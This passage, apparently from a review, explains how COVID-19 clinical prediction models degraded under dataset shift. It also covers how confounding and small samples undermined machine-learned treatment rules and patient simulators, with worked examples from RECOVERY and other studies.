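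Shift also affected some predictions more than others. The share of New York patients on ventilators fell from 16.9% to 10.4%, but the version of NOCOS that predicted ventilation was still well calibrated, with an average gap of 1.7 points. A hospital that had checked only this version would have had no reason to doubt the version that predicted deaths.

The errors mattered most for decisions about patients at high risk. In New York, COPE had a higher net benefit than NOCOS at risk thresholds up to 30%. Above 35%, COPE's net benefit was negative, so a hospital would have done better treating nobody as high-risk than using the model. In the Netherlands, both models had a positive net benefit at thresholds up to 70%.

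### Correcting the average risk

The usual repair for a model like NOCOS is to change its intercept. Bayes' rule shows what this does. For a patient with measurements X,

odds of death = [P(Y) / (1 − P(Y))] × [P(X | died) / P(X | survived)]

The first bracket is the overall odds of death in the hospital. The second describes how much more typical the patient's measurements are of people who died than of people who survived. In a pure label shift only the first bracket changes. In New York it went from 0.21 / 0.79 = 0.266 to 0.101 / 0.899 = 0.112, so every patient's odds should be multiplied by 0.42. On the log-odds scale that means adding

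ln(0.112) − ln(0.266) ≈ −0.86

to the intercept. A patient with a predicted risk of 40% has odds of 0.667. Multiplying by 0.42 gives 0.28, which is a risk of about 22%. In the same way, a risk of 10% becomes about 4.5% and a risk of 80% becomes about 63%.

NOCOS needed a smaller correction (−0.50 in the table) because its date term had already lowered its average prediction to about 15%. This correction lowers a predicted risk of 40% to 29%. After the team adjusted both the intercept and the slope to the second-wave patients, the net benefit of the two models in New York improved substantially and became more similar. Recalibration made little difference in the Netherlands, where the predicted risks of death were already more accurate.

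Recalibration fails when a change affects some patients more than others. Suppose a model gives a 30% risk to both an 85-year-old man breathing without extra oxygen and a 60-year-old woman on a ventilator. Once dexamethasone becomes standard treatment, the woman's risk might fall to 22% while the man's stays at 30%. Recalibration uses only the predicted risk, which was the same for both patients, so it gives them the same new risk. Separating them requires re-estimating the model's weights, which takes data on many more deaths than re-estimating the intercept alone.

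Something like this may have happened when COPE predicted admission to intensive care. Among second-wave Dutch patients under 70, it ranked patients well, with a C statistic of 0.83, but predicted too many admissions. Adjusting the intercept and slope reduced its net benefit at the thresholds where it had been useful. The researchers think that these two adjustments could not correct the shape of the error. The test included only 45 admissions, so chance may have contributed. The slope of 1.56 means that risk differed more between high-risk and low-risk patients than COPE predicted, perhaps because doctors had become better at choosing who would benefit from intensive care.

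Recalibration is also slow, because a hospital using a model of 28-day deaths has to wait four weeks for the outcomes of its most recent patients. In April 2020, doctors were changing their practice faster than that. Recalibration works best once care has settled, as it seems to have done by the autumn.

### Stable death rates that hid a change

A hospital's death rate can stay the same while its model's predictions become less accurate. In *Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality*, Sabzevari, Marateb and colleagues (2026) studied 1,622 patients at Bellvitge University Hospital near Barcelona. Their model uses age, sex, chronic illness, oxygen level and two blood tests, all from the first day, to predict death in hospital within 45 days. They trained it on patients from every wave, then checked each wave separately.

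| | March to September 2020 | October to early December 2020 | December 2020 to February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,071 | 181 | 366 |
| Deaths | 20.1% | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Average predicted risk | 18.1% | 22.5% | 23.5% |
| C statistic | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Patients given steroids | 46% | 83% | 91% |

The predicted risk rose because patients were arriving with worse measurements. The death rate did not rise, so patients with the same measurements as earlier ones must have become less likely to die. The increase in steroid use fits this explanation, although Sabzevari and colleagues warn that their figures cannot show that steroids were the cause.

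A test closer to real use gave a similar result. When the researchers trained the model only on the first wave and applied it to the third, it predicted that 25.5% of patients would die, but 19.4% did. Its C statistic was 0.78. Adding the second wave to the training data barely reduced the error, raising the ratio of observed to expected deaths from 0.76 to 0.78. The second wave added only 181 patients to more than a thousand from the first, so first-wave patients still had the most influence on the model. Giving recent patients more weight, or recalibrating on them alone, might have worked better.

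Models often still ranked patients well by risk after these changes, probably because the signs of severe illness stayed the same even as treatment improved. Crooks and colleagues audited their Nottingham model during the first ten months of 2021, after vaccination had begun and new variants had spread. Its C statistic for next-day admission to intensive care was 0.92. The researchers suggest that severely ill patients still had similar measurements, but that fewer people became severely ill.

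The largest international test also seems reassuring at first. In *COVID-19 machine learning model predicts outcomes in older patients*, Mamandipoor, Bruno and colleagues (2022) trained a logistic regression, a neural network and XGBoost on 2,143 people aged 70 or over who were admitted to European intensive care units before December 2020. They tested the models on 715 admitted later. Although the death rate in intensive care had risen from 41% to 55%, the best model, XGBoost, had a C statistic of 0.83 for these deaths. All three models scored 0.77 for death within 30 days.

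The models used information that a doctor would not have at admission, including treatments during the stay, such as a tracheostomy (a breathing tube through the neck) or a drug to raise blood pressure, and the day each one started. This gave them an advantage, because a patient who receives a tracheostomy in the second week has already survived the first. The researchers also judged calibration partly by the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome. This score combines ranking and calibration, so a good value does not guarantee that the predicted risks were accurate after such a rise in deaths.

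### Intensive care units where deaths did not clearly fall

Death rates among hospital patients as a whole often fell sharply. At a hospital in Alessandria, in northern Italy, they fell from 28.5% to 16.5% and then 11.3% over three waves, according to *Long-Term Survival among Patients Hospitalized for COVID-19*. Many patients died after being transferred elsewhere, but the six-month death rate, counting all deaths, also fell, from 47% to 27% and then 20.7%.

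In the five French intensive care units, by contrast, deaths within 28 days went from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be chance. Demoule and colleagues planned their study to detect a fall from 35% to 26%, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Their figures are compatible with anything from a rise of about one percentage point to a fall of about nine. The second-wave patients were also older, with a median age of 67 instead of 63, and had less oxygen in their blood. As in Barcelona, better treatment may have offset the effect of patients being sicker. Steroids given on the ward could have contributed to the intensive care group being sicker, by keeping patients who responded to them out of intensive care.

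The reverse happened at the largest academic hospital in Brazil. *Temporal trends of severity and outcomes of critically ill patients with COVID-19* (Freitas, Costa and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,315 intensive care patients from March to June 2020 with 268 from April to July 2021. The share who died within 60 days fell from 49% to 36%. Almost all of the second-wave patients whose virus the hospital could test had the Gamma variant, which many doctors feared was deadlier. But second-wave patients were on average five years younger and less severely ill when they arrived. After the researchers adjusted for age, severity and vaccination, the rate of death was 0.85 times that of the first wave, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.12.

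A change in P(X) may therefore explain much of the improvement in São Paulo. But the adjusted figure also combines several changes that could have worked against each other. The share of patients given steroids in their first 24 hours rose from 25% to 98%, and the share of ventilated patients treated face down rose from 38% to 57%. The hospital was also under less pressure, needing only 58 intensive care beds for COVID-19 in the second wave, compared with 300 in the first, 206 of them in converted wards and operating theatres. If Gamma was more dangerous, better care could have hidden its effect on deaths.

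Small units could hardly have detected a shift. *Evaluation of models for prognosing mortality in critical care patients with COVID-19* (Kieninger, Dietl and colleagues, 2022) covered 59 patients from the first wave and 98 from the second in Regensburg, Germany. Mortality rose from 32.2% to 41.8%, which could be due to chance. First-wave cut-offs for blood acidity, blood pressure and troponin, a marker of heart damage, correctly predicted the outcome for about 75% of second-wave patients who did not need ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. But 35 of these 49 patients survived, so predicting that everyone would live would have been right for 71%.

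### Sepsis alarms from before the pandemic

Shift also affected models that hospitals were already using for other purposes. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of widely used American hospital software, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Many hospitals set it to alert staff at a score of 5 or 6. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems before and after each system's first COVID-19 patient. They used a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

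In the week that began three weeks before the first case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day, so about 9% of patients triggered one. In the week that began three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, or 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the patients who stayed away were mostly healthier than those who remained. Their absence could have raised the percentage to at most 14%, even if none of them would have triggered an alert, and it could not have raised the number of alerts. The extra 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from existing ones whose scores had gone up.

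Nurses at the University of Michigan found the number of sepsis alerts unmanageable, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and say that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This would be a change in P(Y|X), because a fever in hospital often meant a bacterial infection before 2020 but often meant COVID-19 by that April.

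The alert counts cannot confirm this, because Wong and colleagues did not check whether the alerts were correct. Sicker patients would also trigger more alerts from a model that worked as before. Karandeep Singh, who headed Michigan's committee on clinical AI and co-wrote both papers, gives both explanations in Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

A sepsis alert could also be correct but unhelpful. COVID-19 itself causes sepsis, and Shappell and colleagues found it in 28% of hospital stays with a positive test. But hospitals had designed their responses to these alerts for bacterial infections, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and antibiotics do not work against viruses.

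The model was weak even before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 27,697 patients admitted to the Michigan hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Its C statistic was 0.63, and at a threshold of 6 it identified only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A later study of nine hospitals found that its performance varied between hospitals, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The pandemic therefore made a poor alarm more disruptive, but how much accuracy the model lost is unknown.

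Michigan acted within weeks because staff could see the number of alerts every day. They could tell that something had changed without knowing which patients had sepsis, but they would have needed that information to decide whether to recalibrate the model, retrain it or leave it off. A hospital whose model displayed a risk without sounding an alarm would have had no such warning unless somebody was monitoring the model's predictions.

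## Predicting who benefits from a treatment

Even a well-calibrated model that keeps up with changes in care predicts only how a patient is likely to fare under usual treatment, which is not enough for choosing a drug. Suppose two patients each have a 30% risk of dying under usual treatment, and a new drug would lower the risk to 20% for one and raise it to 35% for the other. A perfect prediction model gives both 30%, so the doctor cannot use it to decide which of them should have the drug.

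### Two outcomes for one patient

Let Y(1) be a patient's outcome with the drug and Y(0) the outcome without it, where 1 means death within 28 days and 0 means survival. The individual treatment effect is the difference:

individual effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

The individual treatment effect is −1 for a patient whom the drug saves, 1 for a patient whom it kills, and 0 for a patient who would live or die either way. Nobody can observe it, because each patient either receives the drug or does not. The average treatment effect is the mean of these effects over a group. It equals the death rate if everyone in the group received the drug minus the death rate if nobody did, and researchers can estimate it by comparing patients who received the drug with patients who did not. When researchers say they predict individual benefit, they usually mean the average effect among patients with the same measurements,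 such as 60-year-olds on a ventilator.

Estimating who benefits from a drug requires data on patients who received it and patients who did not. Gao, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *PRCTC*, built a model of response to corticosteroids, the class of steroids that includes dexamethasone, from 666 COVID-19 patients at two Chinese hospitals, all of whom had received them. The model uses C-reactive protein and the share of lymphocytes, two of the three blood tests in the Wuhan decision tree. Patients with bad results on these tests might do badly on steroids and even worse without them, so a prediction of poor "response" is no reason to withhold the drug. *Personalized Assessment of Mortality Risk and Hospital Stay Duration in Hospitalized Patients* likewise models death only among patients who received remdesivir, an antiviral drug, but recommends the model as a tool for optimising remdesivir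 treatment.

### How a useful drug can look harmful

Including untreated patients in the dataset is not enough to predict who benefits from a treatment, because doctors do not choose whom to treat at random. For example, a drug might cut the risk of death by a quarter, from 8% to 6% in moderately ill patients and from 40% to 30% in severely ill ones, and doctors might give it mostly to the severely ill.

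| Patients | Received the drug | Died | Did not receive it | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 moderately ill | 100 | 6 (6%) | 400 | 32 (8%) |
| 500 severely ill | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 126 (25.2%) | 500 | 72 (14.4%) |

The drug helps both groups, but in the bottom row the patients who received it died far more often. A regression that included the drug but not the severity of illness would estimate that the drug doubles the odds of death. This distortion, called confounding by indication, arises because doctors choose whom to treat based on how ill patients are.

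If the record shows how ill each patient was, weighting can remove the distortion. Each patient's weight is one divided by the chance that an equally ill patient received the same treatment. The 120 deaths among severely ill patients on the drug count 1/0.8 = 1.25 times each, and the six among moderately ill patients on the drug count 1/0.2 = 5 times each, which gives 180 deaths per 1,000. The same calculation for patients without the drug gives 240. The average treatment effect is therefore a fall of six percentage points in the death rate, which is correct.

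The calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that the record contains everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the patient's outcome. The second, called positivity, is that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving the drug and some chance of not receiving it. If doctors had given the drug to all 500 severely ill patients, weighting could not have shown how they would have fared without it.

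Both assumptions failed in early 2020. The records often left out frailty and other signs that doctors could see at the bedside. Positivity failed because doctors adopted and abandoned drugs quickly. Many guidelines advised against steroids in the spring, and after June almost every patient on oxygen received them. In the French intensive care units, comparing treated with untreated patients would largely have meant comparing autumn with spring, including everything else that had changed.

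Bustos, Mas Serrano and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Real-World Evidence Analysis of COVID-19 Pharmacotherapy*, studied about 9,000 COVID-19 admissions in the Valencia region of Spain. To calculate weights, they trained models to predict which patients doctors would treat with each drug. The C statistic was 0.97 for lopinavir-ritonavir, an HIV drug, and 0.96 for the malaria drugs chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine. Scores this high would be excellent for predicting death, but here they mean that the patients who received these drugs hardly resembled those who did not, so there was little basis for comparing them.

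### RECOVERY's answer to the same problem

The RECOVERY trial met both assumptions by assigning treatments at random. It recruited 11,303 patients at 176 British hospital organisations between 19 March and 8 June 2020 (Horby, Lim and colleagues, 2021). Doctors first excluded anyone for whom they thought dexamethasone was clearly right or clearly wrong. A computer then assigned the remaining patients to usual care alone (4,321 patients) or to one of several drugs, including dexamethasone (2,104 patients). Unrecorded characteristics, such as frailty, should therefore have been about equally common in these two groups.

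Within 28 days, 22.9% of the dexamethasone group and 25.7% of the usual care group had died. The trial team had planned in advance to break down the result by the breathing support patients were receiving when they joined. A rate ratio below 1 favours dexamethasone.

| Breathing support | Died with dexamethasone | Died with usual care | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 95 of 324 (29.3%) | 283 of 683 (41.4%) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.81) |
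| Oxygen only | 298 of 1,279 (23.3%) | 682 of 2,604 (26.2%) | 0.82 (0.72 to 0.94) |
| None | 89 of 501 (17.8%) | 145 of 1,034 (14.0%) | 1.19 (0.92 to 1.55) |

Dexamethasone helped patients on a ventilator most. It may have harmed patients who were not receiving oxygen, although that difference could be due to chance. It helped patients who had been ill for more than a week but not those with more recent symptoms. Horby and colleagues suggest that after a week of illness, the immune system was causing more damage than the virus.

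These results also show why a patient's predicted risk of death is a poor guide to treatment. Age was the best single predictor of death in the London test, but the ventilated patients, who benefited most from dexamethasone, were on average ten years younger than the patients without oxygen, who did not benefit. A frail 85-year-old breathing normally and a 60-year-old on a ventilator could have the same predicted risk, but only the 60-year-old would have a good reason to take the drug.

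The trial's hydroxychloroquine result was simpler. Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020) report that 27.0% of 1,561 patients assigned the drug died, compared with 25.0% of 3,155 on usual care, a rate ratio of 1.09 (confidence interval 0.97 to 1.23). The results were similar across subgroups defined by six characteristics the team chose in advance: age, sex, race, breathing support, time since first symptoms and predicted risk of death.

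### Why finding who benefits takes more patients

A difference in a drug's effect between two kinds of patient is what statisticians call an interaction. Detecting one takes many more patients than detecting the drug's average effect. Suppose a trial has N patients, half of them on the drug, and the standard deviation of their outcomes is s. The standard error of the average effect is

2s / √N

To find out whether the drug works better in older patients than in younger ones, researchers estimate its effect separately in each half of the trial. With only N/2 patients, each estimate has a standard error of 2s / √(N/2), which is about 2.8s / √N. Subtracting one uncertain estimate from another adds their uncertainty together, so the standard error of the interaction is

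4s / √N

When a trial's patients are split evenly into two subgroups, the standard error of the interaction, meaning the difference in treatment effect between the subgroups, is twice the standard error of the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of patients, so detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times as many patients as detecting the average effect. Detecting one half as large takes sixteen times as many.

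The RECOVERY team calculated that 2,000 patients on dexamethasone and 4,000 on usual care would give at least a 90% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 20% to 16%, using a strict significance threshold of 0.01. If a drug reduced deaths by six percentage points in one half of the patients and two points in the other, the average reduction would be four points. The difference between the halves would also be four points, but detecting it as reliably would take about 24,000 patients. If the reductions were five points and three, it would take about 96,000.

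RECOVERY found its interaction with 6,425 patients because the difference was much larger. Deaths fell by 12 percentage points among ventilated patients and rose by four among those not receiving oxygen. A trend this strong would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand trials. The team also tested a few subgroups that it had named in advance, whereas a learning algorithm searches many combinations of measurements and is likely to find some that seem to predict benefit only by chance.

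The typical COVID-19 dataset in the BMJ review had 397 patients and 71 deaths. Even if doctors had randomly assigned half of these patients to receive a drug, the confidence interval for its average effect on the risk of death would have extended about 7.5 percentage points on either side of the estimate. For the difference in the drug's effect between two equal-sized groups of patients, the interval would have extended about 15 points on either side.

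### Machine-learned treatment rules

Several teams nevertheless trained models to identify the patients who would benefit. An early example was IDENTIFY, a study that Burdick, Lam and colleagues (2020) call a pragmatic trial in *Is Machine Learning a Better Way to Identify COVID-19 Patients*, although they did not randomise treatment. The algorithm came from Dascena, where several of the researchers worked. The algorithm used XGBoost on 12 bedside and laboratory measurements, including blood pressure, oxygen saturation and lactate, to choose patients for hydroxychloroquine.

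The study enrolled 290 patients at six American hospitals between March and June 2020, and 142 of them received the drug. The algorithm selected 43 patients, of whom 26 received the drug. After adjustment for age, illness and other differences, the hazard ratio for death among the 43 was 0.29 (confidence interval 0.11 to 0.75), which means the daily rate of death was about 70% lower with the drug. Their estimated survival was 82.6% with the drug and 51.2% without it. Among all 290 patients, the hazard ratio was 1.59, which if anything suggests harm.

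The result comes from 26 treated and 17 untreated patients. If the adjusted survival figures are close to the raw ones, only about 13 of them died. The unadjusted hazard ratio was 0.53, which could easily have been due to chance. The definition of treatment may also have created some of the apparent benefit. Patients counted as treated if they received the drug at any point in their stay, so anyone who died before a doctor could prescribe it counted as untreated. Burdick and colleagues acknowledge the small numbers and possible unmeasured confounding, and call for a randomised trial.

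RECOVERY did not test exactly the patients whom the algorithm selected, and it used a higher dose. Its patients received 400 mg twice a day after a loading dose, whereas the most common dose in IDENTIFY was 200 mg twice a day. A low dose might therefore still help a particular kind of patient, but nothing in RECOVERY's six subgroups points to such a benefit, and other machine-learning evidence does not support it either. *Disentangling the Association of Hydroxychloroquine Treatment with Mortality in Covid-19 Hospitalized Patients* used clustering, which groups similar patients, and suggested that the drug might help those at low risk. The patients selected in IDENTIFY, however, were sicker than the rest. Such a contradiction would be unsurprising if both findings came from chance or confounding.

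Part of the same team then turned to drugs with more support from trials. Lam, Siefkas and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning as a Precision-Medicine Approach to Prescribing COVID-19 Pharmacotherapy*, trained one model for remdesivir and one for corticosteroids on the records of 2,364 patients from American hospitals. They kept the later patients for testing, 185 for remdesivir and 826 for steroids. Neither drug was associated with longer survival in the patients as a whole or in those on oxygen. Among the patients the models selected, the hazard ratios were 0.40 for remdesivir and 0.56 for steroids (p = 0.04 for both). The paper gives 1 March 2020 as the end of the steroid model's training period, which is probably a mistake, since American hospitals are unlikely to have admitted the 645 COVID-19 patients in the training set by then.

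RECOVERY showed that steroids had a clear average benefit for patients on oxygen, but the records did not reveal it. A dataset too small or too confounded to detect an average effect is unlikely to show reliably which patients benefit, because that requires more patients. For remdesivir, Lam and colleagues note that interim results from Solidarity, a large World Health Organization trial, showed no reduction in deaths in any group of patients.

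### A label that measures risk

The way these models learned also casts doubt on their results. Nobody can observe whether a drug helped a patient, so Lam and colleagues trained on a substitute. They put patients in the positive class if they received the drug and did well, or went without it and did badly. Everyone else went in the negative class. For a given kind of patient, the model's score therefore estimates

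(chance of receiving the drug × chance of doing well with it) + (chance of going without it × chance of doing badly without it)

If half of all patients receive the drug, this score rises and falls with the true benefit. If few do, the second part gets most of the weight, and the score mostly measures how likely a patient is to die. Suppose a useless drug goes to one patient in ten. A patient with a 95% chance of survival scores 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14. A patient with a 40% chance scores 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.58, and so appears far more likely to benefit, even though the drug helps neither of them.

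Bustos and colleagues used the same kind of label for six drugs in Valencia. They trained on records from ten health departments and tested on 2,390 admissions from two others. They weighted patients to correct for doctors' choices, but the weights did not change the overall share who received each drug, so this problem remained. The table shows the share of admissions in which patients received each drug, along with the test results. Of all the test patients, 16% died.

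| Drug | Share who received it | C statistic on test patients | Deaths among patients the model selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azithromycin | 46% | 0.51 | 15% |
| Corticosteroids | 43% | 0.55 | 22% |
| Chloroquine or hydroxychloroquine | 19% | 0.66 | 30% |
| Lopinavir-ritonavir | 11% | 0.74 | 30% |
| Tocilizumab | 9% | 0.73 | 51% |
| Remdesivir | 6% | 0.73 | 50% |

The models seemed to work better, and selected sicker patients, for drugs that doctors used less often. One would expect this if the models for the rarer drugs had mostly learned to predict death. For the two common drugs, where the label comes closer to measuring benefit, the scores were close to chance. The steroid model had scored 0.75 on patients from the departments that supplied its training data.

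Among the patients whom the models selected, the hazard ratio for death was 0.21 for tocilizumab, which suppresses part of the immune response, and 0.41 for remdesivir. The apparent benefit of tocilizumab is much larger than the benefit dexamethasone gave to ventilated patients in RECOVERY. The remdesivir result is almost the same as in the American study, but the two studies used the same method, so they may agree only because they share its errors.

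Bustos and colleagues ran a useful check. They retrained the models for the three drugs with significant results on randomly assigned labels, so that the models could learn nothing about benefit, then compared treated and untreated patients among those these retrained models selected. For remdesivir and tocilizumab, the apparent benefit was no longer significant. For lopinavir-ritonavir it remained, so the researchers attributed it to confounding and discarded the result, even though the adjusted hazard ratio had been 0.24 in the whole test group. The check can expose confounding that affects all patients, but it is less likely to expose confounding concentrated in the sickest, because a random selection contains few of them. Adjustment worked as intended for azithromycin and hydroxychloroquine, which looked beneficial in the raw data but not afterwards.

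### Predictions that make themselves come true

A model can also change the outcomes that researchers later use to judge it. Suppose a hospital's model predicts a 70% risk of death for each of 100 patients, but only 40 of them would die if they received ventilators. The hospital is short of ventilators, and doctors who trust the predictions give them to other patients. Without ventilators, 70 of the 100 die. The predicted and observed death rates match, so the model appears well calibrated even though 30 of the deaths were avoidable. Retraining the model on these patients would reinforce the error.

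The opposite can happen when a forecast leads to better care. If nurses watch high-risk patients more closely and fewer of them die, a useful model appears to overestimate risk. A hospital that recalibrated the model would then lower the predicted risks for the patients its warnings help.

Doctors can make the first kind of error without an algorithm, because they make forecasts too. Records from 2020 include patients whom doctors judged too old or frail to survive on a ventilator and who died without one. A model trained on those records learns to predict death for such patients, but it cannot show how many would have lived with more treatment.

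In IDENTIFY, doctors could see the algorithm's scores but were not required to look at them or act on them. They gave hydroxychloroquine to 60% of the patients the algorithm selected and 47% of the others. The selected patients were sicker, which may explain the difference, but the scores may also have influenced some prescriptions. The study therefore could not reliably show what would have happened without the model.

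### Simulated patients in 2026

More recent models forecast a whole course of illness, and some let a user enter a treatment and see how the forecast changes. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether such changes are right. Its model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, trained on the records of 127,332 intensive care patients in one Boston-area health system. The model generates a patient's record one entry at a time. To estimate the chance of an event such as death or ventilation, the researchers generate 50 possible futures for each patient and count how many include it. On 19 forecasting tasks, the model's average C statistic was 0.836, against 0.834 for the best of 144 conventional set-ups trained for those tasks.

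To ask what a drug would do, the researchers insert an order for it into the record and compare the futures that follow with futures in which the drug is forbidden. They state that the difference is a causal effect only if the two assumptions of no unmeasured confounding and positivity hold, and they designed tests that could show a failure:

- Known side effects appeared as expected. Insulin, for example, made low blood sugar more likely. Doctors rarely prescribe a drug for its side effects, so these are less exposed to confounding by indication.
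- An order for pantoprazole, a stomach drug that should not affect blood pressure or potassium within hours, barely changed the forecasts.
- For patients with high potassium, insulin correctly raised the chance that the next reading would be lower, by 1.8 percentage points. But potassium chloride, which adds potassium, raised it by 1.3 points.

The last result is a clear failure. A doctor would probably order potassium for such a patient only after deciding that the high reading was false, so the order is a sign that the next reading will be lower. Similarly, norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, slightly reduced the forecast chance of adequate pressure, because doctors order it for patients whose pressure is not recovering. A standard statistical model trained on the same records made a larger mistake of the same kind with norepinephrine, so the problem seems to come from the records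 as well as the network.

Lyu and colleagues also simulated two randomised trials. In RECOVERY, dexamethasone cut deaths among ventilated patients, with a rate ratio of 0.64. The simulated risk ratio was 0.95 (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.04), close to no effect. The simulation did not copy the trial exactly, since it identified COVID-19 from diagnosis codes entered at discharge and counted deaths in hospital instead of within 28 days. The simulation of the second trial, ROSE, matched the real result, which was that a muscle-relaxing drug made no difference to deaths. But no single order changed the predicted risk of death by more than 2.5 percentage points, so the model would probably have matched any trial that found no effect. The researchers conclude that the model is not yet a "digital twin", a virtual copy of a patient on which doctors could try out treatments.

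*DRIFT* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that forecasts 27 measurements up to 48 hours ahead, given an hour-by-hour plan of whether the patient will receive vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. On one American database, its average error for blood pressure was only 0.67% lower than that of a similar model. When the researchers replaced patients' real treatment sequences with altered ones, its forecasts worsened by more than the other model's did, which shows that it uses the treatment plan. The test does not show that the model uses the plan correctly, because a model that had learned to associate vasopressors with low blood pressure would also do worse with a false plan. The researchers say that they do not estimate what would have happened under a different treatment.

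A third simulator concerns hospitals more than treatments. In *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on records from one Boston hospital and placed its simulated patients in a virtual unit with limited beds and staff. Simulated stays averaged 2.92 days, compared with 2.80 for real ones, but 44% of simulated patients started breathing support, compared with 30% of real patients. The team then tested dealing with urgent tasks first. When staff were scarce, this reduced waiting for urgent care by 15.8 hours per simulated patient, and by 15.0 hours in a replay of real patients' records. Li and colleagues say that the model learns associations under past care and does not estimate how delays would affect survival. This matters less for planning beds and staff, because a manager mostly needs to know how many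 patients will need care if doctors go on treating them as before.

### When no trial exists

In March 2020, doctors had to choose treatments for COVID-19 without any trial results, and records were the only evidence from patients. Later trials still left gaps. *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* notes that the RECOVERY trial grouped several levels of oxygen support together and that patients and doctors knew who was receiving dexamethasone. The trial also collected no laboratory results, so it could not show whether the drug worked better in patients with more inflammation. Records contain those results and include the kinds of patients whom trials exclude. *Assessing the effects of therapeutic combinations on SARS-CoV-2 infected patient outcomes* suggests that machine learning on records may also supplement trials, particularly for combinations of drugs.

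That paper also suggests that its models may be valid because they correctly linked age and chronic illness with death, but this is weak support for their conclusions about drugs. Doctors assign drugs but not age, so a model can get the effect of age right and still be wrong about treatments. The inert and opposite drugs in the TWICE tests are better checks, because comparisons using them can go wrong in the same way as the real comparison.

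Using patient records instead of running a trial can save less time than it seems. The RECOVERY team announced its dexamethasone result less than 100 days after drafting the trial protocol, and British practice changed the same day. Some Dutch hospitals took up to six months just to share their data. IDENTIFY appeared in November 2020, five months after RECOVERY had stopped assigning patients to hydroxychloroquine because it found no benefit. Some earlier observational studies of the drug had reported a benefit and others had not.

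Records are more useful for deciding what to test next, or where a trial is impossible, provided that researchers check their results against drugs with known effects. Outside knowledge can also help. Qian and colleagues, for example, built their dexamethasone model on pharmacological equations. Trials can also answer finer questions, such as which dose to give. RECOVERY later compared doses, and *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)* reports that higher doses harmed patients who were short of oxygen but not on breathing support.

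RECOVERY relied on ordinary hospital records. Staff filled in one short online form for each patient, and the team took much of the information on deaths and breathing support from routine national data. This was little enough work that hospitals could enrol about 10% of all COVID-19 inpatients in the United Kingdom during the first wave.

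## Adding pharmacology and data from outside the outbreak

In early 2020 there was little data on COVID-19 patients, but pharmacologists already knew how the body clears dexamethasone, doctors knew how age affects the outcome of influenza, and intensive care units had years of records of patients on ventilators. A model trained only on one hospital's COVID-19 patients uses none of this. Data on 397 patients with 71 deaths are only enough to estimate about four parameters, so a more detailed model has to draw on other sources.

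A small calculation shows the benefit and the danger of doing so. Suppose that diabetes has a weight of 0.4 in a regression trained on influenza patients. Researchers expect the COVID-19 weight to be similar, and they express this as a standard deviation of 0.2 around 0.4. Their own 397 patients give a weight of 0.9, with a standard error of 0.3. The usual way to combine the two estimates is to count each in proportion to one over its squared uncertainty:

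(0.4 / 0.2² + 0.9 / 0.3²) / (1 / 0.2² + 1 / 0.3²) ≈ 0.55

The standard error falls from 0.3 to 0.17, which would otherwise take more than three times as many patients. But if diabetes is more dangerous in COVID-19 and 0.9 is correct, the combined estimate is worse than the local one. With four times as many local patients and the same local result, the combined estimate would rise to 0.72. Outside knowledge therefore has the most influence when local data are scarcest, which is also when researchers are least able to detect errors in it.

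### A drug model inside a neural network

The hybrid model by Qian and colleagues, which they call the latent hybridisation model, takes its outside knowledge from pharmacology. It forecasts a patient's bedside readings and blood tests, given the doses of dexamethasone that doctors plan to give. At its core are five quantities that laboratories can measure but hospitals usually do not:

- I, the innate immune response, which is the body's fast, general defence
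- V, the amount of virus
- T, the adaptive immune response, a slower defence by cells that target this particular virus
- P, the concentration of dexamethasone in the blood
- D, its concentration in lung tissue

Five differential equations give the rate at which each quantity is changing, based on the current values:

dI/dt = aV + bVI − cI + E·Iʰ / (Kʰ + Iʰ) − k·D·I

dV/dt = pV − qVI − rV·Tᵐ

dT/dt = sI

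dP/dt = −wP, with a jump at each dose

dD/dt = wP − uD

In the first equation, the virus triggers the immune response (aV) and amplifies it (bVI), while immune cells die off (−cI). The fourth term represents runaway inflammation, which levels off at a maximum of E. The last term represents the drug, which suppresses the response in proportion to the drug's concentration in the lungs. In the second equation, the virus multiplies and the two immune responses remove it.

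The last two equations describe how the drug passes from the blood into the lungs and then disappears. With invented rates of w = 0.2 and u = 0.1 per hour, the lung concentration peaks after about seven hours at half the starting level in the blood. A quarter of the dose is still in the blood at that point. By 24 hours the lung concentration has fallen to about a sixth of that starting level. A neural network would have to learn this rise and fall from the records of patients who received the drug, whereas the hybrid needs only the two rates. The five equations have 14 unknown coefficients in total.

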